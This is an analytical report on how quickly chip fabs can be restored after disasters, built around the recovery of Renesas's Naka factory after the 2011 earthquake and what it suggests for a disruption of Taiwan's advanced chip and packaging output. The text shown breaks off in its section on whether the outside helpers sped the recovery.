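# Emergency restoration of chip production after disasters, and what it suggests for a Taiwan disruption

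## How a chip factory makes wafers and what has to be restored after a disaster

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Earthquakes, fires, power failures and wars have all stopped fabs, for hours to many months. Some fabs resumed production much sooner than their owners first forecast, and the best-known example is the recovery of Renesas's Naka factory in Japan after the 2011 earthquake. These recoveries are relevant to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train and run AI models. A war, a blockade or a very large earthquake could cut off that supply. How fast a crash programme could restore it depends partly on money and labour, and partly on physical steps that neither can speed up much.

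### From bare silicon to finished wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make one layer, a fab typically deposits a film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive polymer and shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the pattern. A developer then washes away part of the polymer, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the polymer no longer covers it. After cleaning and measuring the wafer, the fab repeats the process for the next layer. The exposure step is called lithography, and a modern advanced logic wafer goes through it 80 or more times, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Logic chips process data, while memory chips store it.

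Older chips needed fewer passes but still took many steps. *Process Integration*, part of an online course from Kiel University, lists 57 deposited layers, 73 etching steps, 19 lithography steps and 158 measurements for a 16-megabit memory chip of a much earlier generation. The course's introduction, *Getting Started*, says a normal chip takes about 500 steps in all. In Singal's *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* (2026), the consultant Pareekh Jain put the upper end at 1,000.

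Wafers travel in lots of 25 and return to the same kinds of machine many times, unlike cars moving down an assembly line. The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) lists this pattern among the reasons wafer fabrication is so hard to manage. After a disaster, if a fab has lost its only machine of some type, every lot that needs that machine stops there, even if all the others work. A fab with 90% of its machines running may therefore make much less than 90% of its normal output.

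Cycle time is the time a wafer takes from first step to last. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides it into processing, waiting and transport, and waiting is a large part. According to the Kiel course, a wafer would take weeks if it never had to wait, but takes months in practice. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites the US Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 figures of roughly 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The paper notes that these are not measurements of fabs in 2026, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude.

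### What a fab depends on

Power has to be restored first because almost everything else runs on it. Losing power in the middle of a step can ruin the wafers inside a tool, and it also stops the pumps, chillers and air filters. Water is nearly as important. The fab constantly rinses wafers with water from a large purification plant in the basement, because ordinary water would leave minerals behind. The fab also uses hydrofluoric acid, the extremely poisonous gases arsine and phosphine, and silane, a gas that can explode. These chemicals are routine in normal operation but a serious hazard after a fire or earthquake.

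The wafers are processed in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tight control of temperature, humidity and vibration. A speck of dust far too small to see can spoil a circuit. The tools must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so an earthquake that causes no visible damage can still knock a lithography scanner out of alignment.

Fabs also depend on people more than their automation suggests. Staff carry out quality checks at various points, and the line does not proceed without them. When workers at Samsung Electronics held a one-day labour action in April 2026, output in the affected shift reportedly fell 58% in contract chipmaking and 18% in memory, an analyst told Singal.

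### The order of recovery

After a disaster, the owner has to make the site safe to enter. Structural engineers inspect the building while gas crews look for leaks. Nobody knows how bad the damage is until they finish, and a forecast made in the first few days may well come from people who have not yet seen the cleanroom.

Crews next repair the building and its utilities, which include power, cooling, exhaust, water and gas lines. Much of this equipment sits underneath the cleanroom. Danish Faruqui, who heads the consultancy Fab Economics, told Singal that these lower floors can also take substantial time to repair after a severe earthquake. Once air handling works again, crews can close up the cleanroom, clean every surface and run the filters until particle counts fall back within specification.

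Then technicians, many of them from the companies that built the tools, inspect each tool, replace broken parts, and level and recalibrate it. Engineers must then requalify the tool before using it on wafers for sale, by running fresh or half-processed test wafers through it and measuring the results. A customer may add its own tests before it accepts chips from the restored line.

Requalification takes time even when nothing is broken. Faruqui estimated that after a seven-day strike, a fab at 28 nanometres, an older process generation, might need two weeks to return to full volume, and a fab at 3 nanometres, one of the newest, might need four to six weeks. These figures are one consultant's judgement rather than measurements.

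Once the tools are qualified, the fab starts new wafers. By then, engineers have sorted the work in progress (wafers that were partly processed when production stopped) into those they can finish and those they must scrap. The new wafers take the full cycle time to make, and then the chips are packaged (mounted in protective cases with electrical connections) and given a final test before the first shipment leaves.

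Much of this work can overlap. Buyers can order spare parts on the day of the disaster. Crews can restore the cleanroom one bay at a time, behind temporary walls, so tool repair can begin in one bay while builders work in another. Engineers can requalify each tool as it becomes ready. A fab can start wafers before all its tools work, because a new wafer takes weeks to reach the machines that lay down the upper wiring. But engineers cannot calibrate a scanner until power and temperature are stable, and each wafer must go through its hundreds of steps in order.

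### Time to first shipment

For a customer, the account reduces to two lines of arithmetic:

*time to first shipment = non-overlapping steps + cycle time*

*customer's shortage = time to first shipment − stock on hand*

"Non-overlapping" means that each step counts only for the weeks it adds to the schedule. Stock is measured in weeks of normal use and includes finished chips held by the maker, distributors and the customer. If stock exceeds the time to first shipment, there is no shortage.

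Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Step | Weeks it takes | Weeks that overlap earlier steps | Weeks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe access | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Building and utilities | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cleanroom | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool repair and calibration | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Requalification | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Packaging and final test | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The restoration steps take 14 weeks in total. Production then has a cycle time of 12 weeks, so the first shipment leaves in week 26. A customer with 8 weeks of stock is short of chips for 18 weeks.

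If a crash programme halves the 12 weeks between the disaster and the first new wafer, the first shipment moves to week 20 and the shortage falls by a third, to 12 weeks. The reduction is only a third because wafer processing, packaging and testing still take 14 weeks. Doubling the customer's stock to 16 weeks, without a crash programme, would cut the shortage slightly more, to 10 weeks.

The arithmetic is too pessimistic when work in progress survives, as it often does. A wafer with three weeks of processing left can then ship long before any new wafer does. A fab can also shorten the cycle time of urgent lots by sending them to the front of every queue, which cuts the waiting but not the processing. Software has so far done little to speed up the physical work. *Between Spark and Silicon* reports 40- to 60-fold acceleration in some of the computing that goes into masks, but only about 3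 to 5% more throughput from equipment in selected uses of AI inside fabs.

### Four milestones that reports confuse

News reports and company statements use "recovery" for at least four different events. The invented fab above can serve to separate them.

- First tool running: one machine works again, perhaps in week 8. This is good for morale and means little for supply.
- First wafer input: the fab starts its first new wafers, in week 12.
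- Wafer input back to normal: the fab starts as many wafers per week as before the disaster. If the ramp takes 8 weeks, this happens in week 20.
- Shipments back to normal: the last effects of the stoppage have worked through processing, packaging and testing, in week 34.

Companies often declare recovery when wafer input is back to normal. In the example, that would be week 20, six weeks before the customer receives any newly made chips and 14 weeks before deliveries return to their old level. The 18-week estimate of the shortage is also optimistic, because it ends with the first shipment and early shipments are small.

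Comparing recoveries at different milestones can make them look more different than they were. Singal compares chipmakers in Taiwan, which reportedly restored around 70% of affected tools within 10 hours of the 2024 earthquake, with Renesas, which needed more than three months to recover from a fire in 2021. The fire was surely more damaging, but the Taiwanese figure is a count of restored tools and the Renesas figure is the time to some later stage of recovery, so together they don't show how much longer Renesas took to recover.

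### Three ways to regain output

Repair in place means restoring the damaged fab itself, following the steps above. Its big advantage is that the process recipes, trained staff and most customer approvals already exist.

Transfer means making the lost chips in another existing fab. This avoids building work and tool repair, but the receiving fab needs spare capacity and has to qualify the chip on its own tools. Qualification is harder when the processes are less alike. According to the glossary of *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, products of the same technology share around 90% of their process flow and products of different technologies about 50%. A customer with a second source, another factory already able to make the same chip, has done most of the qualification work in advance, but few customers have one for leading-edge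 chips. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, notes that customers settle most chip designs one to three years ahead, which in 2026 has left them largely dependent on one supplier for 3-nanometre chips.

New build means constructing and equipping a fab that did not exist before the disruption. It is by far the slowest of the three. According to Tung, TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, began installing equipment in its first Arizona fab in 2022 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Construction of its Dresden fab, which is for older processes, began in late 2024, with production due by late 2027. These are peacetime schedules. An emergency might shorten them, or lengthen them if the toolmakers and engineers were also busy repairing plants elsewhere.

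### Taiwan's share, and why AI chips depend on it

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), a November briefing from the US Congressional Research Service. In April, an Intel executive told US lawmakers that Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips was above 90%, S&P Global reported.

That number is probably at the top of the plausible range. The research group Epoch AI credits TSMC with about 90% of the world's advanced production. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, places more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity on the island, and an even larger share of its advanced output. Multiplying these shares puts Taiwan somewhere between 81% and 90%. Looser definitions of "advanced" give lower numbers. The market researcher TrendForce includes everything from 16 nanometres down, which according to Tung gives Taiwan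 about 68% of capacity in 2021 and a forecast 56% or so in 2030. TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that is one company's share across old and new processes, so it is a poor guide to the island's share of the newest ones.

An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 cannot be made without an advanced logic chip, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins the two closely enough for data to pass between them at great speed. TSMC's version of that process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Packaging also takes longer than the two weeks in the invented example. Epoch AI places it roughly 8 weeks before shipment, and fabrication of the logic roughly 16 weeks before.

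Advanced packaging may be even more concentrated than logic chip production. TSMC does almost all of it, according to a New York Times report summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), and every advanced packaging plant in Tung's list of TSMC sites at the end of 2025 is in Taiwan. Most of the advanced chips TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, the trade publication SemiMedia reported. TSMC is targeting 2029 for its first packaging plant in Arizona, and Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at a nearby campus in 2028, according to TrendForce (2026).

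Advanced logic production has more capacity that could be redirected to AI chips than packaging does. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. If Taiwan lost logic fabs, surviving fabs elsewhere could in principle make AI chips instead of phone and computer processors, though transferring production would be difficult. Packaging has no comparable pool of capacity to redirect. The slack in logic has probably shrunk since 2025, because AI chips have been moving to 3 nanometres. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) describes TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as continuously fully used, even as the company raises its target to 165,000 wafers a month.

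## Renesas's Naka factory after the 2011 earthquake

The recovery of Renesas Electronics' Naka factory is the most closely documented case of outsiders helping to repair a badly damaged fab, though the chips made there were far simpler than the AI chips TSMC makes today. The factory, about 110 kilometres northeast of Tokyo, stopped when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake hit northeastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Renesas restarted it 82 days later. The company published its plans as they changed, and Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reconstructed the case from the Japanese press and checked it against the company's releases. Matsuo knew the fabs well from ten years as an adviser to Renesas's predecessors, and he writes mostly from the chipmaker's side.

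### Two production lines

Renesas formed in April 2010, about a year before the earthquake, when NEC Electronics merged with a company that combined the chip divisions of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric. Naka, a former Hitachi site, accounted for about 15% of the group's capacity and had two lines in separate buildings, N2 and N3. The N2 line made microcontrollers for cars on 200 mm wafers at 90 to 130 nanometres, and the N3 line made system chips for mobile phones on 300 mm wafers at 40 nanometres and above.

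A microcontroller is a small programmable chip that controls a device, such as a fuel injection system. A car at the time needed more than 50, and an expensive one needed about 100, according to Sasaki's lecture slides in *Disaster Management and JIT of Automobile Supply Chain*.

Naka probably made at most 20% of the world's car microcontrollers. Matsuo gives that figure for Naka and 44% for Renesas as a whole, which would mean that Naka made nearly half of the company's car microcontrollers. WardsAuto's *Japanese auto industry driving toward recovery* put Naka's share of them at a quarter, or about 11% of the world's supply. Renesas's president, Yasushi Akao, wrote in a letter to customers that Naka made a little under 20% of the company's microcontrollers of all kinds. Cars accounted for about 45% of the company's microcontroller sales, according to Renesas's *FY11/3 Financial Results*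 (2011). With these numbers, Naka's world share could reach 20% only if almost all of its microcontrollers went into cars, and Renesas listed general-purpose ones among the factory's products.

### The damage

The earthquake stopped production at five Renesas fabs and three assembly and test plants. Two weeks later, Naka was the only fab still closed because of earthquake damage, according to Renesas.

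At first nobody could inspect the factory properly. A nearby electrical substation had failed, and on 18 March Renesas still had to restore part of the power before it could assess the cleanrooms, according to its *UPDATE 4- Regarding the Impact of the March 11 Earthquake* (2011). Ali Sebt, chief operating officer of the American subsidiary, recalled in ElectroIQ's *Renesas* (2011) that staff made their first inspections by flashlight. There was some early doubt whether the site could be saved. The lights came back on in the 300 mm cleanroom on 20 March and in the 200 mm cleanroom on 24 March.

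Accounts of the damage differ a good deal. In the mildest, a letter of 28 March printed in Evertiq's *Renesas updates on Japanese manufacturing*, Akao wrote that the building was safe, with partial damage to ceilings, walls and wiring. Engineers had found no large misalignment of equipment on the 300 mm line, though many tools had internal damage. The 200 mm line looked much the same as far as they had inspected it. Matsuo writes that walls and ceilings collapsed, that people could walk into the cleanrooms in street shoes, and that the earthquake partly or completely destroyed hundreds of precision machines. According to The Detroit Bureau, the earthquake ripped some of the largest machines from the floor and turned them upside down.

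A retired production expert whom Toyota recalled to lead its part of the repair described the work anonymously in The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013). He remembered aftershocks every two hours, dangerous high-voltage lines and pipes leaking concentrated acid. By his count, crews had to repair, reinstall or align 1,700 pieces of equipment. They also sent 150 chemical pumps back to the manufacturers, who rebuilt and returned them within ten days.

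Akao may have understated the damage, since he was writing to worried customers before the inspections were complete. The later accounts may be biased too, because they come from people describing a success. Renesas's financial records are a partial check on both. The company allowed 43.1 billion yen for repairs and only 6.2 billion for buildings and equipment that it had to scrap. Although old tools have low book values, which makes the scrapped share look smaller than it was, the gap still suggests that most of the tools were damaged but repairable. This would have made the recovery faster, because a fab that has lost most of its tools must wait for manufacturers to build new ones.

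### Planned and actual dates

The repair ran around the clock, and at its peak more than 2,500 people a day from customers, toolmakers and builders helped with it. The table shows what Renesas planned, when it announced each plan, and what happened.

| Milestone | Planned date (date of announcement) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test production, 200 mm line | 23 April (22 April) | 23 April |
| Test production, 300 mm line | No earlier public target | 25 April |
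| Mass production, 200 mm line | July (28 March), 15 June (22 April), 1 June (11 May) | 1 June |
| Mass production, 300 mm line | July (28 March), 6 June (11 May) | 6 June |
| Wafer input back to normal | End of July (11 May) | Unclear |
| First shipments of newly made chips | End of August (11 May) | Probably late August |
| Supply back to normal, including other fabs | End of October (11 May), end of September (10 June) | Mid-September |

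Renesas met every target whose outcome is clear, but it set some of them very late. On 22 April, for example, it announced that test production would begin the next day. Its 11 May announcement is better evidence of good planning, because Renesas (2011) gave restart dates for both lines three to four weeks ahead and met them. In June, Renesas (2011) reported that the test wafers had matched pre-earthquake quality and reliability, and moved the target for full supply a month earlier. Renesas beat the new target by about two weeks.

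It is less clear whether Renesas met its July target for wafer input. Toyota's expert remembered Naka being at full production in August. But in October Sebt said Naka had reached 90% of its original capacity in September, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011). If Sebt was right, Naka by itself missed the July target. But the May announcement was ambiguous, and the target may have included wafers that Renesas was starting at other sites.

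Accounts also differ on when the first new chips shipped. Matsuo gives 1 August, which is the restart date plus two months of production. Renesas planned to ship from the end of August, nearly three months after the restart, and The Japan Times' *Renesas coming back online early* (2011) reported the same. Late August is more plausible, because two months may cover only wafer processing, without packaging and testing.

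The mid-September recovery in supply included chips made outside Naka. In Renesas' *Annual Report 2011* (2011), Akao's opening message says that the factory's output had returned to its old level, but a later page explains that the total combined Naka's output with substitute production at other Renesas factories and at foundries, which are contract chipmakers. The company expected Naka's own chips to reach only about 35% of pre-earthquake supply in late September, according to Fudzilla's *Renesas has recovered*. This is compatible with Sebt's 90% because wafers that Naka started in September would not reach customers until about December. The chips arriving in September came from the much smaller number of wafers it had started in early summer.

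### How much faster than expected?

Matsuo writes that the helpers cut the time to restart from six months to three. Other accounts give reductions of one to six months, mainly because they start from different forecasts.

| Forecast of the restart | Forecast date | Days after the earthquake | Saved by restarting on day 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 21 March, according to Matsuo | 1 September | 174 | 92 days (53%) |
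| Estimate of 21 March, according to Sasaki | 1 August | 143 | 61 days (43%) |
| Public target of 28 March | Early to mid-July | 112 to 126 | 30 to 44 days (27 to 35%) |
| Public target of 22 April | 15 June | 96 | 14 days (15%) |

Matsuo and Sasaki report the same estimate with dates a month apart. Matsuo's date, September, looks somewhat more likely because he cites a Renesas document and Toyota's expert independently remembered a September start.

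The expert recalled that on 1 April Renesas expected basic repairs to take two and a half months, mass production to start in September and the first chips to reach customers in January 2012. Shipments in late August were therefore about four months early. He also said that full production in August came six months earlier than first estimated. Neither date he gave supports the six-month figure, so he was either using another forecast for full production or misremembering. A September restart and January delivery are also about four months apart, longer than Matsuo's two months or the three that Renesas planned.

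Accounts of how far ahead of schedule the recovery ran also used different baselines. Dan Mahoney, head of Renesas's American subsidiary, told The Detroit Bureau that even the most aggressive early plan would have taken at least three months longer than the actual recovery, which fits the September forecast. In August, ElectroIQ put the recovery about 30% ahead of schedule, which fits the public July target.

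It would be a mistake to credit the helpers with the whole difference between September and June. On 21 March the cleanroom for car microcontrollers was still dark. A week later Akao had toured the factory and agreed with his engineers that the cleanroom and production equipment were usable. The forecast improved by a month or two in that week, when crews could have repaired very little. Much of that improvement probably came from better information. (Some of it may be only apparent, since the July target was for restarting part of production and the September one was for mass production.)

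The public July target is a stricter baseline, but using it could understate how much time the helpers saved if Renesas was already counting on them when it set the date. One to three months seems a fair range for the time saved. There was no similar factory recovering without outside help to compare it with, so the evidence can't narrow the range much further.

### What the faster repair did for customers

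By Matsuo's figures, a customer's wait for new chips would have been six months to restart plus two months of production, or eight months. It became three plus two, or five. Halving the repair time therefore cut the wait by three-eighths, or about 38%. The general rule is:

*share of the wait saved = share of repair time saved × repair time ÷ (repair time + production time)*

With Matsuo's numbers, this is 1/2 × 6/8 = 3/8.

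The estimated reduction in the wait is smaller under less generous assumptions. If shipment came three months after restart, as the company's dates imply, the wait fell from nine months to six, or by a third. If the baseline is also the public July target, the wait fell from about seven months to six, or by a seventh. Even if crews had repaired everything overnight, customers would still have waited two or three months for chips.

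Stock covered part of the wait. In his letter of 28 March, Akao estimated that finished chips and partly completed goods in the assembly lines would cover about 70% of the Naka orders due by the end of May. In April, a company spokeswoman told WardsAuto that existing stock and production at two other factories would cover every order on time. Sebt admitted to ElectroIQ that luck had helped, because an unrelated surplus had built up over several quarters and lasted until about May. He thought the result would have been disastrous if the earthquake had come during a shortage.

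For about three months, from the end of May to the end of August, customers could expect little old stock from Renesas and no new chips from Naka. They depended on their own inventories, partly processed wafers that had survived, and production that Renesas had moved elsewhere.

### The cost to Renesas

Renesas first put its earthquake losses at 65.5 billion yen, about 85% of them at Naka.

| Item | Billion yen |
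|---|---|
| Repairs to buildings and equipment | 43.1 |
| Scrapped inventory | 7.3 |
| Scrapped buildings and equipment | 6.2 |
| Fixed costs while factories stood idle | 5.9 |
| Cancelled leases and other items | 3.0 |
| Total | 65.5 |
| Expected insurance payments | −16.0 |
| Net loss | 49.5 |

The company then added 11.9 billion yen for April to June, mostly fixed costs during the stoppage. After completing most of the work, it compared its repair allowance with actual spending and reversed 11.1 billion yen of the charge, according to Renesas (2011). These changes nearly cancel out, leaving a net loss of about 50 billion yen, or roughly $600 million at 83 yen to the dollar, the rate in the company's accounts for the quarter of the earthquake.

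The true cost of the rescue was higher. Toyota's expert said that nobody paid the helpers a fee, so their employers presumably bore much of the cost of their time. The figure also excludes lost sales. Renesas's *Financial Report 2012* (2012) shows that its sales fell 22% in the following year, from 1,137.9 to 883.1 billion yen. The earthquake was only one possible reason, because weak demand and floods in Thailand also hurt Japanese manufacturers that year.

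### Toyota's lost production

Toyota closed all its Japanese plants from 14 to 26 March, although the earthquake had damaged few of them. It restarted three hybrid models on 28 March and reopened all 17 plants on 18 April, at half their normal rate. Matsuo compiled the industry's figures for cars built in Japan, as changes from the same month of 2010:

| Month of 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda | All makers in Japan |
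|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% | −60.1% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% | −8.9% |
| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% | +1.8% |
| September | +1.2% | −6.7% | −21.2% | −4.5% |
| October | +33.5% | +32.9% | +18.3% | +20.3% |

Toyota's shortfall from March to July 2011 was roughly 2.2 months of production, based on its average monthly output in 2010. By the end of 2011, it had made up roughly 0.7 months' worth.

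Naka was probably responsible for less of this than the usual account implies. Toyota's first survey identified 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. Toyota was still short of about 150 parts in April and about 30 in May. The list included chips, but also rubber parts, chemicals and small metal components.

Toyota's output had mostly recovered by June and was back above the previous year's level in August. Renesas restarted Naka on 1 June but planned to ship no new chips from it until the end of August, so Toyota's recovery cannot have come from wafers started at the repaired factory. It came from other suppliers' recoveries, from stock, and from chips that Renesas finished or made elsewhere.

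The repair may still have helped before any new chip arrived. On 22 April, Toyota (2011) expected production in Japan to be fully normal only in November or December. On 11 May, the same day Renesas announced its earlier restart, Toyota brought the recovery forward to June. A carmaker can use up its remaining chips in June if it expects new ones in late August, but it has to ration them if it expects none until January. There is no direct evidence that Toyota reasoned this way about Renesas's chips, though Matsuo writes that it changed its forecast once it had a reasonable prospect of securing enough parts. The repair may also have prevented a second fall in production in the autumn, when the stocks would have run out.

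### Why separate suppliers all depended on Naka

Toyota had tried to avoid relying on one supplier. It cut the share of its fuel injection control systems that it bought from Denso, its largest parts supplier, from 74% in 1992 to about 44% by 2007. After the earthquake it found that all its direct suppliers of these systems used the same Renesas microcontrollers, all made at Naka. Honda's three suppliers of these systems, Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems, also got the same chips from Naka.

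Sasaki describes this supply chain as a diamond. Carmakers buy from many direct suppliers, which buy from many smaller firms, but further down the chain everyone depends on a few specialists. This raises the risk that several suppliers stop at once. If two suppliers each have a 1% chance of a long stoppage in a given year, and their stoppages are independent, the chance that both stop is 0.01%. If every stoppage comes from a factory they share, the chance is 1%, and the second supplier adds no protection.

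Toyota generally tracked its parts only down to the second tier of suppliers, and Renesas could be in the fourth or fifth. But Matsuo finds it hard to believe that nobody at Toyota knew of the risk, and thinks Denso at least must have. He gives two reasons why they did not act on it.

The first is quality at a low price. Denso allowed about one failure per million car chips, compared with about 200 per million for consumer electronics, and required the chips to work in extreme heat and cold and last 20 years. Renesas reported about one defect per 2.5 million microcontrollers, which few other companies could match.

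The second is software. Each buyer wrote its own programs for the microcontrollers, which made them hard to replace even though they were catalogue products. Engineers could program another maker's chip to carry out the same functions, but it might respond at a different speed. In a fuel injection system, they would then have to retune many settings to keep the car safe and reliable. Buyers judged that doing all this twice wasn't worth the cost.

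In May, Renesas said that its other factories could make only about half of Naka's products. The company had inherited its factories from three firms with different processes. Buyers also certified individual production lines, so Renesas could not freely change a tool or a recipe. Matsuo cites a suggestion that this certification prolonged the recovery.

Quick recoveries from earlier disasters may have made relying on one main supplier look safer than it was. Toyota lost its main source of some brake parts when Aisin Seiki had a fire in 1997, and its main source of piston rings when an earthquake hit Riken in 2007. Both times, other companies helped and supply recovered within about a week. But those were mechanical parts, which take far less time to make than chips. Similar cooperation at Naka could speed up the factory's repair, but could do little to shorten the months needed to make chips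 afterward.

After the earthquake, Renesas aimed to be able to restart within one month if another of similar strength hit, and urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips. With one month for repairs and two or three for production, customers would wait three or four months for new chips, and the recommended stock would cover most or all of that time. Toyota had built a database of its indirect suppliers by the summer of 2011, but the database did not yet cover those in Thailand when floods struck there in October, and Toyota again risked running short of about 100 parts.

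## What interview studies say about why the Naka rescue was fast

Researchers began asking participants why Naka was recovering so quickly while the work was still going on. Matsuo interviewed two Renesas directors in July 2011. For *Social Capital, Sense-Making and Recovery from Disaster*, Olcott and Oliver (2014) interviewed 16 senior people at five companies between May and August of that year, because they wanted to hear about the recovery before the participants had settled on a story about it. The companies were Renesas, the car-parts maker Denso, the electronics groups Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, and the materials maker Hitachi Chemical. Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric were both customers of Naka and large shareholders in Renesas.

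Olcott and Oliver explain the speed of the rescue with two ideas from organisational research, social capital and sensemaking. Social capital is the goodwill within a community of firms. They define it to include a sense of obligation to members in trouble, trust that nobody will exploit the situation, and shared knowledge from long dealings with each other. Sensemaking is how people come to understand a situation well enough to act. They argue that at Naka, social capital mainly explains why help arrived so fast, and sensemaking why thousands of strangers worked together so well.

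The second idea comes from studies of disasters. The organisational theorist Karl Weick analysed the Mann Gulch fire, in which frightened firefighters who barely knew each other ignored their leader's order to join him in a safe area and died while running from the fire. Weick argued that a group fails when its members lose a shared picture of what is happening. Olcott and Oliver infer that rebuilding that picture should help a group recover.

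### Why so many firms sent people

The first outside helpers arrived on 28 March, 17 days after the earthquake. Olcott and Oliver attribute most of the delay to the lack of electricity at the site, and Renesas used the time to plan.

Renesas estimated that outsiders contributed about 80,000 person-days and that between 200 and 400 companies took part. That averages about 1,200 people a day over the 65 days until the restart on 1 June. A Toyota technical executive who directed the helpers on site gave a higher total at a seminar in Michigan that December. *大震災の復旧で発揮された“ものづくり精神”* (佐藤 2011), written by an Aichi Prefecture representative who attended, records his total as 130,000 person-days, or 2,000 people a day over the same period. Both averages are possible given the peak of 2,500, and the higher total may cover more weeks. ElectroIQ reported 80,000 *people*, probably because it misread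 person-days as people in the same estimate.

One Renesas interviewee said most of the firms offered help before Renesas asked, and credited the influence of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Denso's interviewee gave much of the credit to Toyota, whose staff could commit people and equipment in an emergency without asking for approval. Two of the five companies also mentioned the trade ministry, METI, which encouraged cooperation through industry associations.

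The helpers started without contracts. Hitachi's interviewee said the company would support the recovery first and negotiate reimbursement afterwards. Renesas said that it and the supporting companies had agreed to divide the costs once the recovery was over. So some of the helpers' employers expected to recover costs, although the retired Toyota official who spoke to The Truth About Cars said the helpers received no fee.

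Self-interest alone could explain much of this. The retired official said that about 70% of Renesas's car microcontrollers went to Japanese carmakers, and those companies were losing production every day. Mitsubishi Electric's interviewee feared that Chinese customers would switch to Siemens or Rockwell if Japanese factories stayed closed.

Obligation and reputation probably mattered too, because self-interest doesn't explain why each firm sent people instead of leaving the job to the others. A carmaker that sends nobody can still buy chips from the repaired factory, unless Renesas favours the firms that helped. But firms that expect to deal with each other for decades, and that meet in the same industry association, will notice who sent nobody. Keihin, one of the fuel-injection suppliers that depended on Naka, sent more than 100 employees a day to its suppliers' damaged factories while still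 repairing its own, according to 佐藤.

It is harder to judge how much time the firms saved by skipping contracts, but my guess is days or weeks, not months. The lack of power kept outsiders away for 17 days anyway, which was long enough to draft a simple agreement with the largest companies, though hardly with hundreds.

### One room and two groups

The rescuers organised themselves in two layers. An Upper Group of representatives from the helping companies met near the factory, decided what to do next and kept their employers in agreement with the plan. Its members stayed throughout. The Lower Group did the repairs, and its members changed as the work moved from the building to the production equipment and then to restarting the process. If the next job needed electrical engineers, for example, the representatives asked their companies to send some.

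The Upper Group worked in what Toyota calls an *oubeya*, or large room. The walls showed what each team was doing, how far it had got and what problems it faced that day. Olcott and Oliver treat this room as the main tool for sensemaking at Naka, because it let people from rival companies see the same information and spot where they could save time.

The retired Toyota official remembered team leaders meeting in a large room twice a day, where they reported only problems and asked for ideas. This is one participant's memory, published two years later, but it fits the Renesas description well, since meetings can focus on problems when progress is already posted on the walls.

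Crews did as many jobs as possible in parallel. While the manufacturers rebuilt the 150 chemical pumps, for example, other crews could repair the rooms and pipes the pumps would return to. The Toyota executive at the Michigan seminar said that the rescuers went through the whole production process to decide which repairs to do first. He also said that Toyota had learned from earthquakes in 1995 and 2007 to send people with good judgement to the site and let them make the decisions.

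The retired official recalled that when Renesas said on 1 April that basic repairs would take two and a half months, he told its engineers that he wouldn't listen to estimates and that the crews would finish in ten days. By his account they did, although aftershocks forced them to redo some of the electrical work. The article's photographs of the repaired factory date from 11 April, ten days later. He also remembered the machines running by the end of April, which agrees with Renesas's dates for test production.

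The ten days and the two and a half months may not refer to the same job. "Basic repairs" could mean power, pipes and walls, or everything that has to happen before engineers calibrate the tools. If Renesas meant the broader meaning, the crews did not do 75 days' work in ten.

### What people without chip experience could do

Many of the helpers had never worked in a cleanroom. Renesas engineers began by teaching them what particles are and why a fab has to keep them out. The Renesas interviewee thought this worked better than a list of rules, and said that non-experts later suggested ideas that made a real difference. This is plausible, because a builder who knows only which materials are forbidden can't judge one that isn't on the list.

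Nobody has published a breakdown of the 80,000 person-days by trade, so we can only infer who did what from the tasks. Electricians, pipefitters and builders from a car company could restore power lines, pipes, walls and ceilings. With some training, almost anyone could help clean. Maintenance staff could disconnect pumps and send them away.

The supply of technicians and parts limited how fast the production tools could be repaired and aligned, and a larger crew of car workers could not have replaced either. Many of the tools were imported, and the technicians responsible for them had gone home after the earthquake. The retired official said the trade ministry helped find them and bring them back. Sebt, of Renesas's American subsidiary, told ElectroIQ that other customers of the equipment makers agreed to wait for items such as gas indicators so that Naka could have them first, and that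 Renesas borrowed spare parts from operations in the US and elsewhere.

In the last phase, engineers adjusted the process until the chips met the required quality. This work depended mostly on Renesas employees who knew the process.

The dates suggest roughly when general labour mattered most. Test production on the 200 mm line began 26 days after the first outsiders arrived, and mass production began 39 days after that. Some repairs surely continued during those 39 days, but the work had shifted towards specialists by then, so doubling the number of helpers would probably have shortened this second period much less than the first.

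### Would Naka have recovered as fast without the helpers?

Olcott and Oliver conclude that the damaged factories would have needed many more months to recover without this mobilisation. The University of Edinburgh's *Businesses hit by disaster can learn from Japan quake response* (2014) also calls the pooling of resources vital to the speed of recovery.

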